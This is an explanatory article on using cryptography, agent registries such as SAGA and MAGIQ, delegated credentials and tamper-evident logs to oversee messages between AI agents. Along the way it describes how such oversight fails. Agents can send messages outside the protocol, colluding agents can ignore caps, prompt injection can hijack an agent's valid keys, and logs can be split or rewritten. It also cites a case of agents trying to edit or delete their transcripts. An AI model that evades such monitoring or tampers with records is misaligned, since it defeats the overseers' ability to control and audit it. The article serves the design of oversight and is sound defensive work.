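# Could one cryptographic protocol enforce oversight of all communication between AI agents?

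## What the proposal asks for, and the cryptographic tools it would use

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and takes actions, such as calling tools or messaging other programs, to carry out a task. Companies use agents to search databases, write software and place orders, and much of that work consists of sending messages. Several designs for overseeing agents therefore focus on those messages. If every message had to pass through one cryptographic scheme, the scheme could identify the sender, record the content, prove which software sent the message and let an overseer read or block it. An overseer is anyone with the right to watch or stop agents' messages, whether the company that operates the agent, an auditor or a public authority.

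Cryptography gives precise guarantees only about messages that have gone through the scheme. Most of the difficulty lies in making agents send all their messages through it.

### The messages at issue

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only produces text. A program around it, the runtime, passes it the user's request, the earlier messages and a list of available tools, then reads the output. If the output contains a request for a tool, the runtime calls that tool, adds the result to the messages and runs the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit. Tool calls therefore pass through ordinary software outside the model, and a component that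 checks them could be placed there.

Suppose a buyer's agent needs to order pumps for its company. It sends a message to a tool by querying the company's stock database. It starts a second agent, called a subagent, and tells it to compare freight prices and report back. It asks the purchasing manager to approve a price. Then it sends the offer "500 pumps at $40, delivery 1 March" to the supplier's agent, which another company operates.

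Standards work concentrates on some of these messages. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal opinion published on the blog of the IETF, which writes many internet standards, predicts that agent-to-agent and agent-to-tool messages will need a common standard because they often cross from one organisation to another. It sees less need for a standard between people and agents. That seems right for interoperability but less obviously right for oversight, since the instruction to the subagent or the note to the manager may contain the reason for the offer, and neither has to leave the buyer's company.

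A common format for tool calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard for connecting AI systems with data sources. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026). A request contains an identifier, a method name and some parameters, and the response repeats the identifier. In the July 2026 version, each request is self-contained, with no session. Over the web, its headers also include the method and the tool's name, so a gateway (an intermediary server) can route or refuse the request without opening the body. A gateway that reads only headers could detect that the buyer's agent called the stock tool, but not that the request was about 500 pumps. It could not reliably identify the sender either. According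 to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the sender reports its own name, the protocol does not verify it, and implementers should not rely on it for security decisions. MCP has an authorisation framework for web connections, but a tool that runs on the same machine and communicates with the agent through standard input and output takes its credentials from the local environment. Developers are also responsible for consent. The Model Context Protocol (2025) required host applications to obtain the user's agreement before exposing data to a tool's server.

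Agent2Agent (A2A) covers the offer itself. Google launched it in April 2025, the first stable version appeared in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The supplier's agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed place on the company's web domain. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the card's required fields, which include a name, a description, the agent's skills and the interfaces for reaching it. A cryptographic signature is optional. The buyer's agent fetches the card and sends a message, which may open a task, and the task may produce what Instaclustr and the specification call artifacts, such as an order confirmation. A2A is meant for "potentially opaque" agents that cooperate without access to each other's internal state. An overseer who reads A2A traffic therefore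 sees the offer and the reply, but not how either agent arrived at them. Other agent protocols compete with these two.

### The cryptographic tools, applied to one offer

If the offer crosses the internet as plain text, an eavesdropper on the route can copy it, and a forger can also alter it, drop it or insert another message. The overseer in this example is an auditor whom both companies allow to watch and stop traffic on the route, but who holds no secret keys. The overseer can also read the offer, but if the forger changes $40 to $400, the overseer cannot tell that the buyer's agent never offered $400.

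A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any practical length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same result. If the buyer sends the hash to the supplier by a separate route, the supplier can recompute it and notice the altered price. If the hash travels with the offer, it gives no protection, because the forger can replace both. A hash alone may also fail to keep the offer secret. Quantities up to 1,000, whole-dollar prices up to $100 and any delivery date within a year make 36.5 million possible offers, and someone who has only the hash can try them all on a laptop in about a minute. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing. An auditor who keeps such a hash cannot read the offer, but can later check whether the text the buyer hands over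 is the original.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and anyone with the matching public key can check. The buyer's agent computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), where *m* is the offer, and sends both *m* and *s*. The supplier runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. If even one character of *m* has changed, it returns no. The forger can still send the same valid offer twice, and the supplier's agent might then ship 1,000 pumps, so the signed text needs an order number that the supplier accepts only once. The overseer gains most from signatures, because a court or regulator can check them as evidence without trusting either company. A signature shows that the key was used, but not whether the manager approved the price or whether the program holding the key was the agent the company believed it was running.

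Everyone on the route can still read a signed offer. Public-key encryption hides its contents. The buyer's agent computes *c* = Encrypt(supplier's public key, *m*), and only the supplier's private key turns *c* back into *m*. The eavesdropper still sees the time, the approximate length and the two network addresses. The forger cannot read the offer but can encrypt a false one, because the supplier's public key is public, so encryption does not replace signatures. The overseer now sees exactly what the eavesdropper sees, because reading the message requires the private key, and a legal right to read it makes no difference. The overseer can still block messages, but only by sender, time or size.

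Public-key encryption is slow, so in practice two parties use public-key methods to agree on a shared key, then use that key to both encrypt and decrypt their messages. In the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, they agree on the key through messages that anyone can read. Suppose the public numbers are 23 and 5. The buyer secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder of 5⁴ divided by 23, which is also 4. The supplier secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The buyer then raises the 10 it received to the power 4, and the supplier raises the 4 it received to the power 3. When they divide by 23, both get the remainder 18, which is their shared key. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 4 and 10, and can easily find the secrets from numbers this small, but nobody knows how to do so with existing computers when the numbers have several hundred digits.

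A forger who sits between the buyer and the supplier can run a separate Diffie–Hellman exchange with each, then read and rewrite everything, unless the parties sign what they exchange. If both sides delete their secret numbers afterwards, recorded traffic stays unreadable even to someone who later obtains the companies' long-term keys. Engineers want this property, called forward secrecy, as protection against theft, but it also defeats an auditor who stores encrypted traffic hoping to get the long-term keys by court order. A large quantum computer would break both the Diffie–Hellman exchange and the signatures in common use today. The IETF reports that replacements for key exchange have been deployed, while those for authentication lag well behind. That lag matters for any signed record meant to serve as evidence decades from now.

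So far we have assumed that the buyer knows the supplier's real public key. The buyer can learn it from a certificate, which is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, usually a web domain, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The buyer's software comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. A forger then has to deceive one of these authorities or steal the supplier's private key. The certificate names only the company's domain, so an agent using a valid certificate can still be dishonest or malfunctioning.

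Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects ordinary web traffic, combines these tools. The buyer's software and the supplier's server exchange key values. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages exchanged so far, which prevents the forger in the middle from posing as the server. Both sides then derive shared keys and use them to encrypt all later data, with a check value on each piece to reveal alterations. Client certificates are optional, and many clients instead identify themselves with a password or token sent over the encrypted connection.

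TLS protects the connection but leaves no lasting evidence about the message. Both ends hold the same keys, so either could have fabricated any transcript of what passed between them. If the supplier later claims that the offer was $44, an auditor could settle the dispute with a signature on the offer itself, but not with a record of the TLS connection.

| What protects the offer | Eavesdropper | Forger | Overseer on the route, without keys |
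|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reads it | Changes it unnoticed | Reads and blocks it, cannot tell real from forged |
| Hash sent by a separate route | Reads it | Must control both routes | Notices a change if the hash is at hand, cannot name the author |
| Signature | Reads it | Can only resend or drop it | Reads it, blocks it and can prove which key signed |
| Public-key encryption alone | Sees time, size and addresses | Can send a false offer | Sees what the eavesdropper sees, blocks blindly |
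| Key exchange without signatures | Sees time, size and addresses | Can pose as each side to the other | Sees what the eavesdropper sees, blocks blindly |
| TLS | Sees time, size and addresses | Can only drop or delay it | Sees what the eavesdropper sees, obtains no proof afterwards |
| TLS and a signed, numbered offer | Sees time, size and addresses | Can only drop or delay it | Blind on the route, can verify an offer that either company hands over |

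The last row shows roughly what two careful companies could set up today. This setup keeps outsiders away from the offer and, if one of the companies cooperates, gives an auditor good evidence after the fact.

### The reference monitor and six tests

Computer security has an older account of how to control a program that might misbehave. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

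Anderson set three conditions for the checking mechanism. It must resist tampering, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise, nobody can know that it meets the first two conditions.

It follows from the second condition that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the remaining conditions itself. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system to read or write files, and the operating system mostly ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

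These conditions give six tests for a protocol for overseeing agents' messages. "Always invoked" becomes *coverage*, the share of agents' communication that passes through the protocol. If the buyer's agent sends its offer through the protocol but instructs its subagent outside it, Anderson's corollary applies, and the overseer has to trust both agents on whatever they exchanged. That is a lot of trust, given that Pirch and colleagues think a secure design should treat the model as completely untrusted.

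Overseers often look at messages days or months later, so they depend on a record that resists tampering in two ways. *Integrity* means that a recorded message has not changed since it was recorded, so an offer logged at $40 still reads $40. *Completeness* means that no message sent through the protocol is missing from the record. If the agent made a second offer at $38 and an employee deleted the log entry, every remaining entry could still carry a valid signature, but the record would be misleading. Messages sent outside the protocol are a matter of coverage, not completeness, so even a flawless record doesn't show how much traffic bypassed the protocol.

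Anderson's monitor only compared a user, a file and a permission with a table, so it never had to interpret anything. Overseeing an offer in ordinary language requires both readability and comprehension. *Readability* is the overseer's ability to obtain the message's plain text, which TLS hides from anyone on the route. *Comprehension* is the ability to tell what a readable message is for. The same message, "500 pumps at $40, delivery 1 March", may be a routine purchase, or it may break a spending limit or an export ban. The need for comprehension makes the condition of smallness hard to meet. Specialists can analyse a signature check thoroughly because it is a short, fixed calculation, but a component that judges the purpose of free text would probably have to contain a language model, which nobody knows how to test completely.

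The sixth test is *enforcement*, which means stopping a forbidden message before it takes effect rather than finding it later. The reference monitor did this by intercepting requests for the file. A protocol that only logs the offer lets an auditor discover the improper pump purchase in April, but doesn't prevent it.

### A modest claim and a strong one

Anderson deliberately left some matters out of the reference monitor concept by assuming that the system has positively identified its users, that somebody guards the equipment, and that communications between users and the system are properly protected. Cryptography can provide much of the identification and the protection of communications. It cannot similarly ensure that the monitor is "always invoked", because a signature function runs only when a program calls it, and nothing in the mathematics makes the program call it.

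Current agents illustrate the gap. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents that run on users' own machines. They found that many such agents keep the model, the tools and file access within one zone of trust, and that a separate monitor does not always enforce the security rules. They add that confinement works only if it catches all the relevant effects. IronClaw, one of the four, confines tools that its runtime calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server. NemoClaw, another of the four, confines the whole agent, which removes most of the problem. These agents are a hard case, since the researchers chose them as the type with the broadest and least centrally governed attack surface, and hosted products keep tighter control. But NemoClaw's improvement comes from controlling the environment in which the agent runs, and better message formats or stronger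 signatures would not have produced it.

The modest claim for a cryptographic protocol is that it makes the agents that use it easier to oversee. The table above supports much of this claim. Signatures give an auditor evidence that does not depend on either company's word, and there is no obvious reason why the same tools could not protect a record or identify an agent. The stronger claim is that the protocol enforces oversight of all agents. This requires full coverage, which has to come from something other than cryptography, such as law or control over machines and networks.

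The strong claim looks more plausible in an intermediate case, where a company owns the computers its agents run on. The company can route the agents' traffic through a gateway and block other connections, much as Anderson's monitor worked inside a single machine under a single owner. The Agentic AI Foundation already hosts agentgateway, a project that manages routing, policy and monitoring at this boundary. But the company doesn't control the computers that the supplier's agent runs on, and some agents will never join any protocol.

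## Identifying agents and deciding which may talk to each other

When the buyer's agent connects to the supplier's server over TLS, the certificate shows that the server belongs to the supplier's web domain. It doesn't show which of the supplier's agents is answering, who is responsible for that agent, or whether the supplier wants to hear from the buyer at all. To attribute a message to anyone, an overseer has to know which agent sent it and who is responsible for that agent. The supplier's preference about contact leads to about the simplest rule an overseer could want to enforce, a restriction on which agents may contact each other.

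Syros, Suri and colleagues at Northeastern University (2025) built and measured *SAGA*, a system in which a central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and their agents and decides which agents may initiate contact with which others.

### How an agent gets permission in SAGA

A person has to register before any agent can. If the supplier's sales manager wants to put an agent online, she chooses an identifier (her email address) and a passphrase, generates a signature key pair and obtains a certificate for the public key. An outside identity service confirms to the Provider that she is human. The Provider then stores her certificate and a hash of her passphrase.

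Next she registers the agent. Its name combines her email address with a label such as "orders", and its entry also lists its device and network address. She generates a TLS key pair for it, a long-term pair for access control and a batch of one-time pairs. The agent keeps the private keys, and she sends the Provider the public keys, along with her signatures on the one-time keys and on the agent's details. The Provider checks the signatures, makes sure nobody else has registered the same name or address, and adds its own signature to the entry.

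She also writes a contact policy, a list of rules that each match a pattern of agent names and grant a number of one-time keys. In an example from Syros and colleagues, one rule grants 15 keys to a particular employee's calendar agent, another grants 10 to any calendar agent at the same company, and a third grants 25 to any agent there. The most specific rule applies, so the employee's calendar agent gets 15. An agent that matches no rule gets none.

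The buyer's agent can now try to send its offer:

1. It asks the Provider for access to the supplier's agent. The Provider finds the matching rule, checks that the buyer's agent has keys left, hands over one public one-time key with the supplier's agent's address and certificates, and lowers the count by one.
2. The buyer's agent verifies the sales manager's signatures and opens a TLS connection to the supplier's agent, in which both sides present certificates. It sends the one-time key along with its own Provider-signed entry.
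3. The two agents derive a shared key by Diffie–Hellman. The supplier's agent combines the private half of the one-time key with the buyer's agent's public access key. The buyer's agent combines its private access key with the public one-time key and arrives at the same result.
4. The supplier's agent creates an access token, which contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, a maximum number of requests and the buyer's agent's public access key. It encrypts the token with the shared key, keeps a copy and sends it.
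5. The buyer's agent attaches the token to the offer and to every later request. Each time, the supplier's agent checks that the token was made for this sender, has not expired and has requests left.
6. When the token runs out, the buyer's agent returns to the Provider for another one-time key, and the procedure starts again.

The token is there to save keys. Without it, the sales manager would have to generate and upload a new key for every message.

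### The Provider never sees the offer

From the second step onwards, the Provider takes no part until the token runs out. Syros and colleagues chose this so that the system could grow and depend less on the Provider, but it is also SAGA's main limit for oversight. The Provider knows that the buyer's agent collected a key for the supplier's agent at nine o'clock, and how often it comes back for more. The offer of 500 pumps travels directly between the two agents, so the Provider can't read, record or stop it. SAGA therefore controls who may open contact, but an overseer who wants a record of the messages has to get it some other way.

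Even that rule mostly protects the receiver. The supplier's agent checks the token, and if it skipped the check, no other part of the system would detect it. The policy also covers only incoming contact, so the buyer's company cannot use it to keep its own agent away from a dubious supplier. The system also has no auditor role. Users can deactivate only their own agents, so to stop an agent, a public authority would have to go through its owner or get the Provider to refuse new keys.

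*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes the Provider as both the registry and the access control engine, so it has to be trustworthy. Syros and colleagues assume that it follows the protocol and at worst watches who contacts whom.

### What the checks cost

The researchers tried SAGA on three tasks, and the agents completed all of them. Calendar agents had to agree on a meeting time, email agents had to gather expense-related emails and submit a report, and writing agents with different specialities had to produce a blog post together. For the timings below, the researchers assumed one agent in Asia, one in Europe and the Provider on the US West Coast, with tokens valid for ten requests. The last column is the overhead divided by the total time.

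| Task | Model | Time spent by the model | Network time | Added by SAGA | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 s | 0.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.3% |
| Email | GPT-4.1 | 26.9 s | 1.3 s | 0.165 s | 0.6% |
| Writing | Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 363.6 s | 1.3 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

SAGA adds the same 0.165 seconds each time because the cost comes almost entirely from trips to the Provider. For *m* requests and a token that allows *Q* requests, the researchers model it as

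overhead = (round trip to the Provider + 7 ms of cryptography) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A hundred requests with *Q* = 10 require ten trips. With *Q* = 1 they require a hundred, which would still be small next to the time that a language model takes to write its messages.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026), presented at NDSS, a computer security conference, again reports overhead below 0.6%, with at most 7 milliseconds of cryptography per token and a one-time registration that takes up to 200 milliseconds. It also reports that a register split across seven groups of five machines could serve about 270 million agents. That capacity depends on how long tokens last, which the researchers varied from one minute to 24 hours. They measured roughly 100,000 to 200,000 requests a minute for key operations, and 270 million agents fit within that rate only if each contacts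 the register about once a day. If tokens lasted an hour, the same machines would serve about 11 million agents.

### Verified humans and secret keys

Syros and colleagues ran eight attacks against their system, SAGA. It blocked seven, including attempts to connect without a token, to use another agent's token and to impersonate a registered agent. In the eighth, an agent with a valid token turned hostile, and SAGA could only limit how long that agent kept talking.

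One of the seven results is weaker than it looks. A rogue agent failed to register copies of itself because it could not pass the human check. But the researchers had assumed from the start that no attacker can pass that check, so this result was almost certain. The check also happens only once, when a user opens an account. Registering an agent afterwards requires the passphrase and the user's signing key, and the Provider could not tell the user apart from any software that had obtained both.

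Verification also does not limit how many identities one operator can have. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Syros and colleagues consider SAGA protected against this because every agent has a unique, registered identifier, but one operator can still register many agents under different identifiers. The Provider counts keys separately for each agent, so an operator's total allowance can grow with the number of agents it registers. A limit per person would help if the identity service can tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

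SAGA limits the damage when the other assumption, that keys stay secret, fails. A thief who has only a token can't use it, because the token contains the public access key of the agent it was made for. A thief who also has the agent's private keys can pose as the agent. Syros and colleagues point out that the Provider hands out only one key at a time, but the thief can go back for the next one. With 15 keys and ten requests per token, the thief can send 150 requests to a single recipient before the allowance runs out, unless somebody notices earlier.

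An attacker may be able to misuse an agent without stealing anything. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page or email that the agent will read, and the text causes the agent to send harmful messages with its own valid keys. SAGA explicitly excludes this problem from its goals. An overseer would correctly trace such a message to the buyer's agent and its owner, but would learn nothing about who planted the text.

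### MAGIQ: budgets for a task, with a proof

*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with SAGA, addresses some of these gaps. It keeps the Provider and the registration procedure but lets users set limits in both directions, so the buyer's company can also decide whom its agent may approach. The limits also track the work more closely, because they count task messages, which are structured requests with a purpose, data and context, rather than one-time keys as in SAGA. A user can cap the number of conversations, the number of task messages an agent may send in each, and how long the agent stays active on the task. If the buyer's agent coordinates several others, it gets one total budget to divide among the conversations.

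A hash chain enforces the cap on messages. Suppose the buyer's agent may send three. The agent picks a secret value *s*₀ and uses a hash function H to compute *s*₁ = H(*s*₀), *s*₂ = H(*s*₁) and *s*₃ = H(*s*₂). The manager's software signs *s*₃ together with the number 3. The first message includes *s*₂, and the supplier's agent checks that H(*s*₂) equals the signed *s*₃. The second message includes *s*₁ and the third *s*₀. The buyer's agent then has no values left to reveal, so it can't produce a valid fourth message. The supplier's agent can't produce one either, because nobody knows a feasible way to run a hash function backwards. The real protocol also puts the conversation's identifier and the recipient's name into each hash, so the agent can't use the same chain with someone else.

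The cap holds only if at least one of the two agents is honest, as Avizeh and colleagues state. Two corrupted agents can ignore it together. The cap also doesn't restrict what messages contain, so an agent can break an export ban with a single message.

MAGIQ also replaces the cryptographic methods that a large quantum computer would break. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends phasing out these methods from 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. Quantum-resistant substitutes tend to need larger keys and signatures, and Avizeh and colleagues argue that using them as direct replacements in SAGA would add a lot of computation and traffic. Hash chains avoid much of this overhead because the user signs once per chain instead of once per message.

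MAGIQ's security proof is an advance on SAGA. Syros and colleagues had used automated tools to verify that SAGA authenticates agents and keeps their messages secret, but they did not prove that it enforces the policies. Avizeh and colleagues define an ideal system in which the policies always hold, then prove that an attacker cannot distinguish MAGIQ from it, even when other protocols run alongside. The proof assumes that users are honest, that the Provider follows the protocol, that everyone has access to a reliable clock, and that the certificate authority can tell people from bots. A different organisation therefore now checks that users are human, but the check is no more certain than before. The proof also covers only agents that the attacker takes over before they start communicating, so it does not cover a prompt injection in the middle of a negotiation.

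MAGIQ is meant to make each message attributable to its sender, so that an agent asked to help write attack code could later prove who asked. The protocol seems to fall short of this. The agent that starts a conversation signs its opening message, but later messages contain a check value computed with a key that both agents hold, so the recipient could have made up the text, as with a TLS transcript. The hash chain would prove that the buyer's agent sent a second message, but apparently not that the message offered $40.

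### Delegation chains

SAGA and MAGIQ tie each agent to one user, but a task often passes through several agents. The purchasing manager instructs the buyer's agent, which starts a subagent to compare freight prices, and the subagent queries a freight company. That company's server has to decide whether to answer, with no record of either the subagent or the manager it is acting for. The manager could pass her password down the chain, but then the subagent could do everything she can.

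*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such chains with standards that companies already use. Its authors work for six technology companies, including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. The paper is an IETF draft, which is a work in progress and not a standard.

They treat each agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running program. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that links the identifier to a cryptographic key. The language model must never access the credentials, so that prompt injection cannot extract them. This protects the keys, but a hijacked model could still instruct the surrounding software to send a message that uses them.

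For delegation they rely on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar. The manager logs in to her company's authorization server and approves the request, and the server gives the agent a code. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token that names the agent and the manager in separate fields. The stock database can then base its decision on both identities, and the agent never receives the manager's password.

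An access token can usually be used for more than one transaction, so passing it along is risky. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging it for a narrower one. A transaction token can be limited to a single order of $20,000, so a thief could not raise the amount or use it for another order. To reach the freight company, the agent first exchanges its token for a grant, then presents the grant to the freight company's authorization server, which issues its own token. This works only if the freight company's server accepts grants from the buyer's server, which the two companies have to arrange beforehand.

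The chain has two weak points. The manager's instruction is in ordinary language, such as "find the cheapest freight", and somebody has to translate it into specific permissions. Kasselman and colleagues leave that translation out of scope, although it determines how much the agent may do. The access token they describe names only one agent and one person, so an overseer who wants to know which subagent acted on whose instruction has to piece this together from other token fields and logs. The draft recommends making this reconstruction possible but does not require it.

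### Revocation and ownership

When an agent misbehaves, someone must be able to withdraw its permissions quickly. In SAGA, the sales manager can block the buyer's agent in her contact policy, and the Provider will then give it no more keys. Syros and colleagues write that an existing token also stops working when its holder is deactivated or loses its place in the policy. But the checks they list for an incoming request cover only the sender, the expiry time and the request count, and none involves contacting the Provider. A hostile agent with a 24-hour token and a generous request limit might therefore keep talking for most of a day, unless the supplier's agent deletes its own copy of the token. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this exposure but also reduce the number of agents that the Provider can serve.

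Kasselman and colleagues likewise present short lifetimes as an alternative to revoking credentials. If a credential lasts an hour and the operator discovers a problem after five minutes, the agent could still use it for another 55 minutes. To prevent this, services can subscribe to alerts about revoked sessions or raised risk levels. Kasselman and colleagues require a service that receives an alert to act on it "without undue delay", but they set no time limit and leave the subscription optional. A subagent with tokens from three companies can keep working with any company that hasn't received the alert.

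Short-lived credentials also make it harder to find a responsible person later. Suppose an auditor discovers that a workload made a forbidden offer a year ago. The credential has expired, and the workload may have run for only ten minutes. The draft requires the log to include the agent's identifier, but it requires the person or system behind the agent to be included only "when present". Agents can also obtain tokens on their own behalf, in which case there may be no person to record. Unless the company kept a separate record of who was in charge of that workload, the auditor can trace the identifier only to the company.

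SAGA does better here, because a person signs every agent's registration. Even so, the signature leads to an email address, and the sales manager may have left the company by then. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists attributing actions to specific agents, their users, or other actors as one of three functions such infrastructure should have. To attribute old messages, somebody would have to keep a register that outlasts both the credential and the agent and names the person or company answerable for each agent at each date. SAGA's Provider already holds most of this data and could serve as the register if it kept the entries of deactivated agents.

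## Keeping a record that cannot be quietly altered

A register can show an overseer who was responsible for an agent last year. To find out what the agent sent, the overseer also needs a record of its messages and a way to tell whether anyone has changed that record. The people and programs with the most reason to change it often have access to it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after which investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves.

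### Chaining three messages

Suppose the buyer's company records three messages:

1. To the supplier: "500 pumps at $40, delivery 1 March"
2. From the supplier: "Accepted, order 7731"
3. To the freight company: "Collect 500 pumps on 28 February"

In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. With H as the hash function, the recorder computes

h₁ = H(message 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, message 2)
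h₃ = H(h₂, message 3)

An employee later changes $40 to $44 in message 1. This changes the message's hash, but the second entry still contains the old h₁, so an auditor who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch. The employee can fix the mismatch by putting the new hash into the second entry. That changes h₂ and breaks the link to the third entry, so the employee has to recalculate h₃ as well. This takes a computer a few microseconds, and afterwards the chain is consistent again.

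An auditor can detect that the chain was rewritten only by comparing it with an older copy of h₃. Those 32 bytes are enough to reveal any later change to the three messages, but an auditor who arrives a year later needs a copy saved at the time.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a recorder for agents' actions, tested by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. The simulated forger evidently left the later hashes unchanged. Recalculating them would have hidden the change from the hash chain at every position.

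Everyone who checks a record also has to hash exactly the same bytes. "$40" and "40.00 USD" mean the same thing but have different hashes, and so do two copies of a message with their fields in different orders. Brömme therefore wants fixed rules for ordering, character encoding and timestamps. Without them, an unaltered record can fail the check, and a dishonest company can blame formatting for a mismatch caused by tampering.

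### A tree of eight messages

Checking a long chain is slow. To confirm that message 3 belongs to a chain of a billion entries, an auditor who holds only the latest hash has to recalculate nearly all of them. A Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs and then hashes the pairs, makes this much faster. Suppose five more messages follow the first three, and *a* to *h* are the hashes of the eight messages:

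```
                  root
              /          \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
```

Here *ab* = H(*a*, *b*), *abcd* = H(*ab*, *cd*), and so on up to the root. The log keeper publishes the root and the number of entries.

The freight company now wants proof that the record contains message 3, its collection order. This is an inclusion proof, and it consists of the three hashes *d*, *ab* and *efgh*. The freight company

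1. hashes its own copy of message 3 to get *c*,
2. computes *cd* = H(*c*, *d*),
3. computes *abcd* = H(*ab*, *cd*),
4. computes H(*abcd*, *efgh*) and compares the result with the published root.

If they match, message 3 is in the tree, because nobody knows how to find a different text that leads to the same root. The freight company doesn't see the other seven messages, but it does receive *d*, the hash of message 4, so the recorder should again add a random number to each message before hashing.

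A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root H(*abcd*, *ef*) when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The keeper sends *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*. The auditor checks that H(*abcd*, *ef*) matches the saved root, then computes *efgh* = H(*ef*, *gh*) and checks that H(*abcd*, *efgh*) matches the new root. Both calculations use the same *abcd* and *ef*, so the first six entries are unchanged. If somebody had altered message 2 in between, *abcd* would be different, and the keeper could not find three values that reproduce both roots.

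Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log with 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an upper limit of one more hash for a consistency proof, or 992 bytes. It also specifies one byte to put in front of each message before hashing and a different byte for each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a message.

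### Certificate Transparency

Laurie and colleagues specify these trees to address a problem with TLS certificates. A certificate authority can issue a certificate for the supplier's domain to a forger, either by mistake or because an attacker has broken into the authority. The supplier may never find out, because the forger shows the certificate only to the victims.

Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs. The authority sends a log a preliminary version of the certificate, and the log keeper returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time. The authority can include the timestamp in the finished certificate, and browser makers later began rejecting certificates without one. The supplier, or a service working for it, regularly downloads the new entries and looks for certificates the supplier never ordered. This does not prevent false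 certificates, but a forger can no longer use one in secret.

The timestamp also helps keep the log keeper honest. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the keeper cannot produce it, the promise signed in the timestamp is evidence against the keeper. In some newer logs, the developer Filippo Valsorda explains, users' software checks an inclusion proof from the start instead of accepting a promise.

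Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The supplier's agent could refuse every offer that came without a log timestamp, which would give the buyer a reason to log its offers. The log would need only a hash of each offer, not the text. Bad entries would be harder to find than with certificates. A domain owner can spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, but an outside auditor has no list of the offers the buyer's agent was supposed to make.

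### Split histories and witnesses

A log keeper can defeat all these checks by keeping two trees. Suppose the keeper is colluding with the buyer. The keeper shows the supplier a tree in which message 1 offers $40 and shows the auditor one in which it offers $38. Each reader gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs for one tree, so neither detects the discrepancy. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried ten such splits, and neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of them.

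The supplier and the auditor would discover the fraud as soon as they compared roots. The keeper can't merge the two versions later, because no single tree can extend both, so to hide the fraud it has to prevent the two readers from comparing roots for as long as the log exists. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) calls such a forked view "permanent and easily detectable", but detecting it still requires someone to compare the roots.

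Independent organisations called witnesses do the comparing, and each stores the size and root of the last tree it saw. When the keeper publishes a new root, each witness checks a consistency proof from the old root to the new one and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, lets readers require signatures from several witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

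The protection depends on how many signatures readers require. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the keeper needs eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses must sign both roots, which an honest witness would not do. In general, if readers require *N* signatures out of *M*, the keeper must corrupt at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses. If readers required only two out of five, the keeper could show one history to two witnesses and another to two others, without corrupting any of them. The same can happen if the supplier and the auditor rely on entirely different witnesses.

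Witnesses don't check what the entries contain. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* gives the example of a log for firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness could not tell whether an entry was legitimate. In a log of agents' offers, a witness would confirm that the supplier and the auditor see the same entry, even if no one had made that offer.

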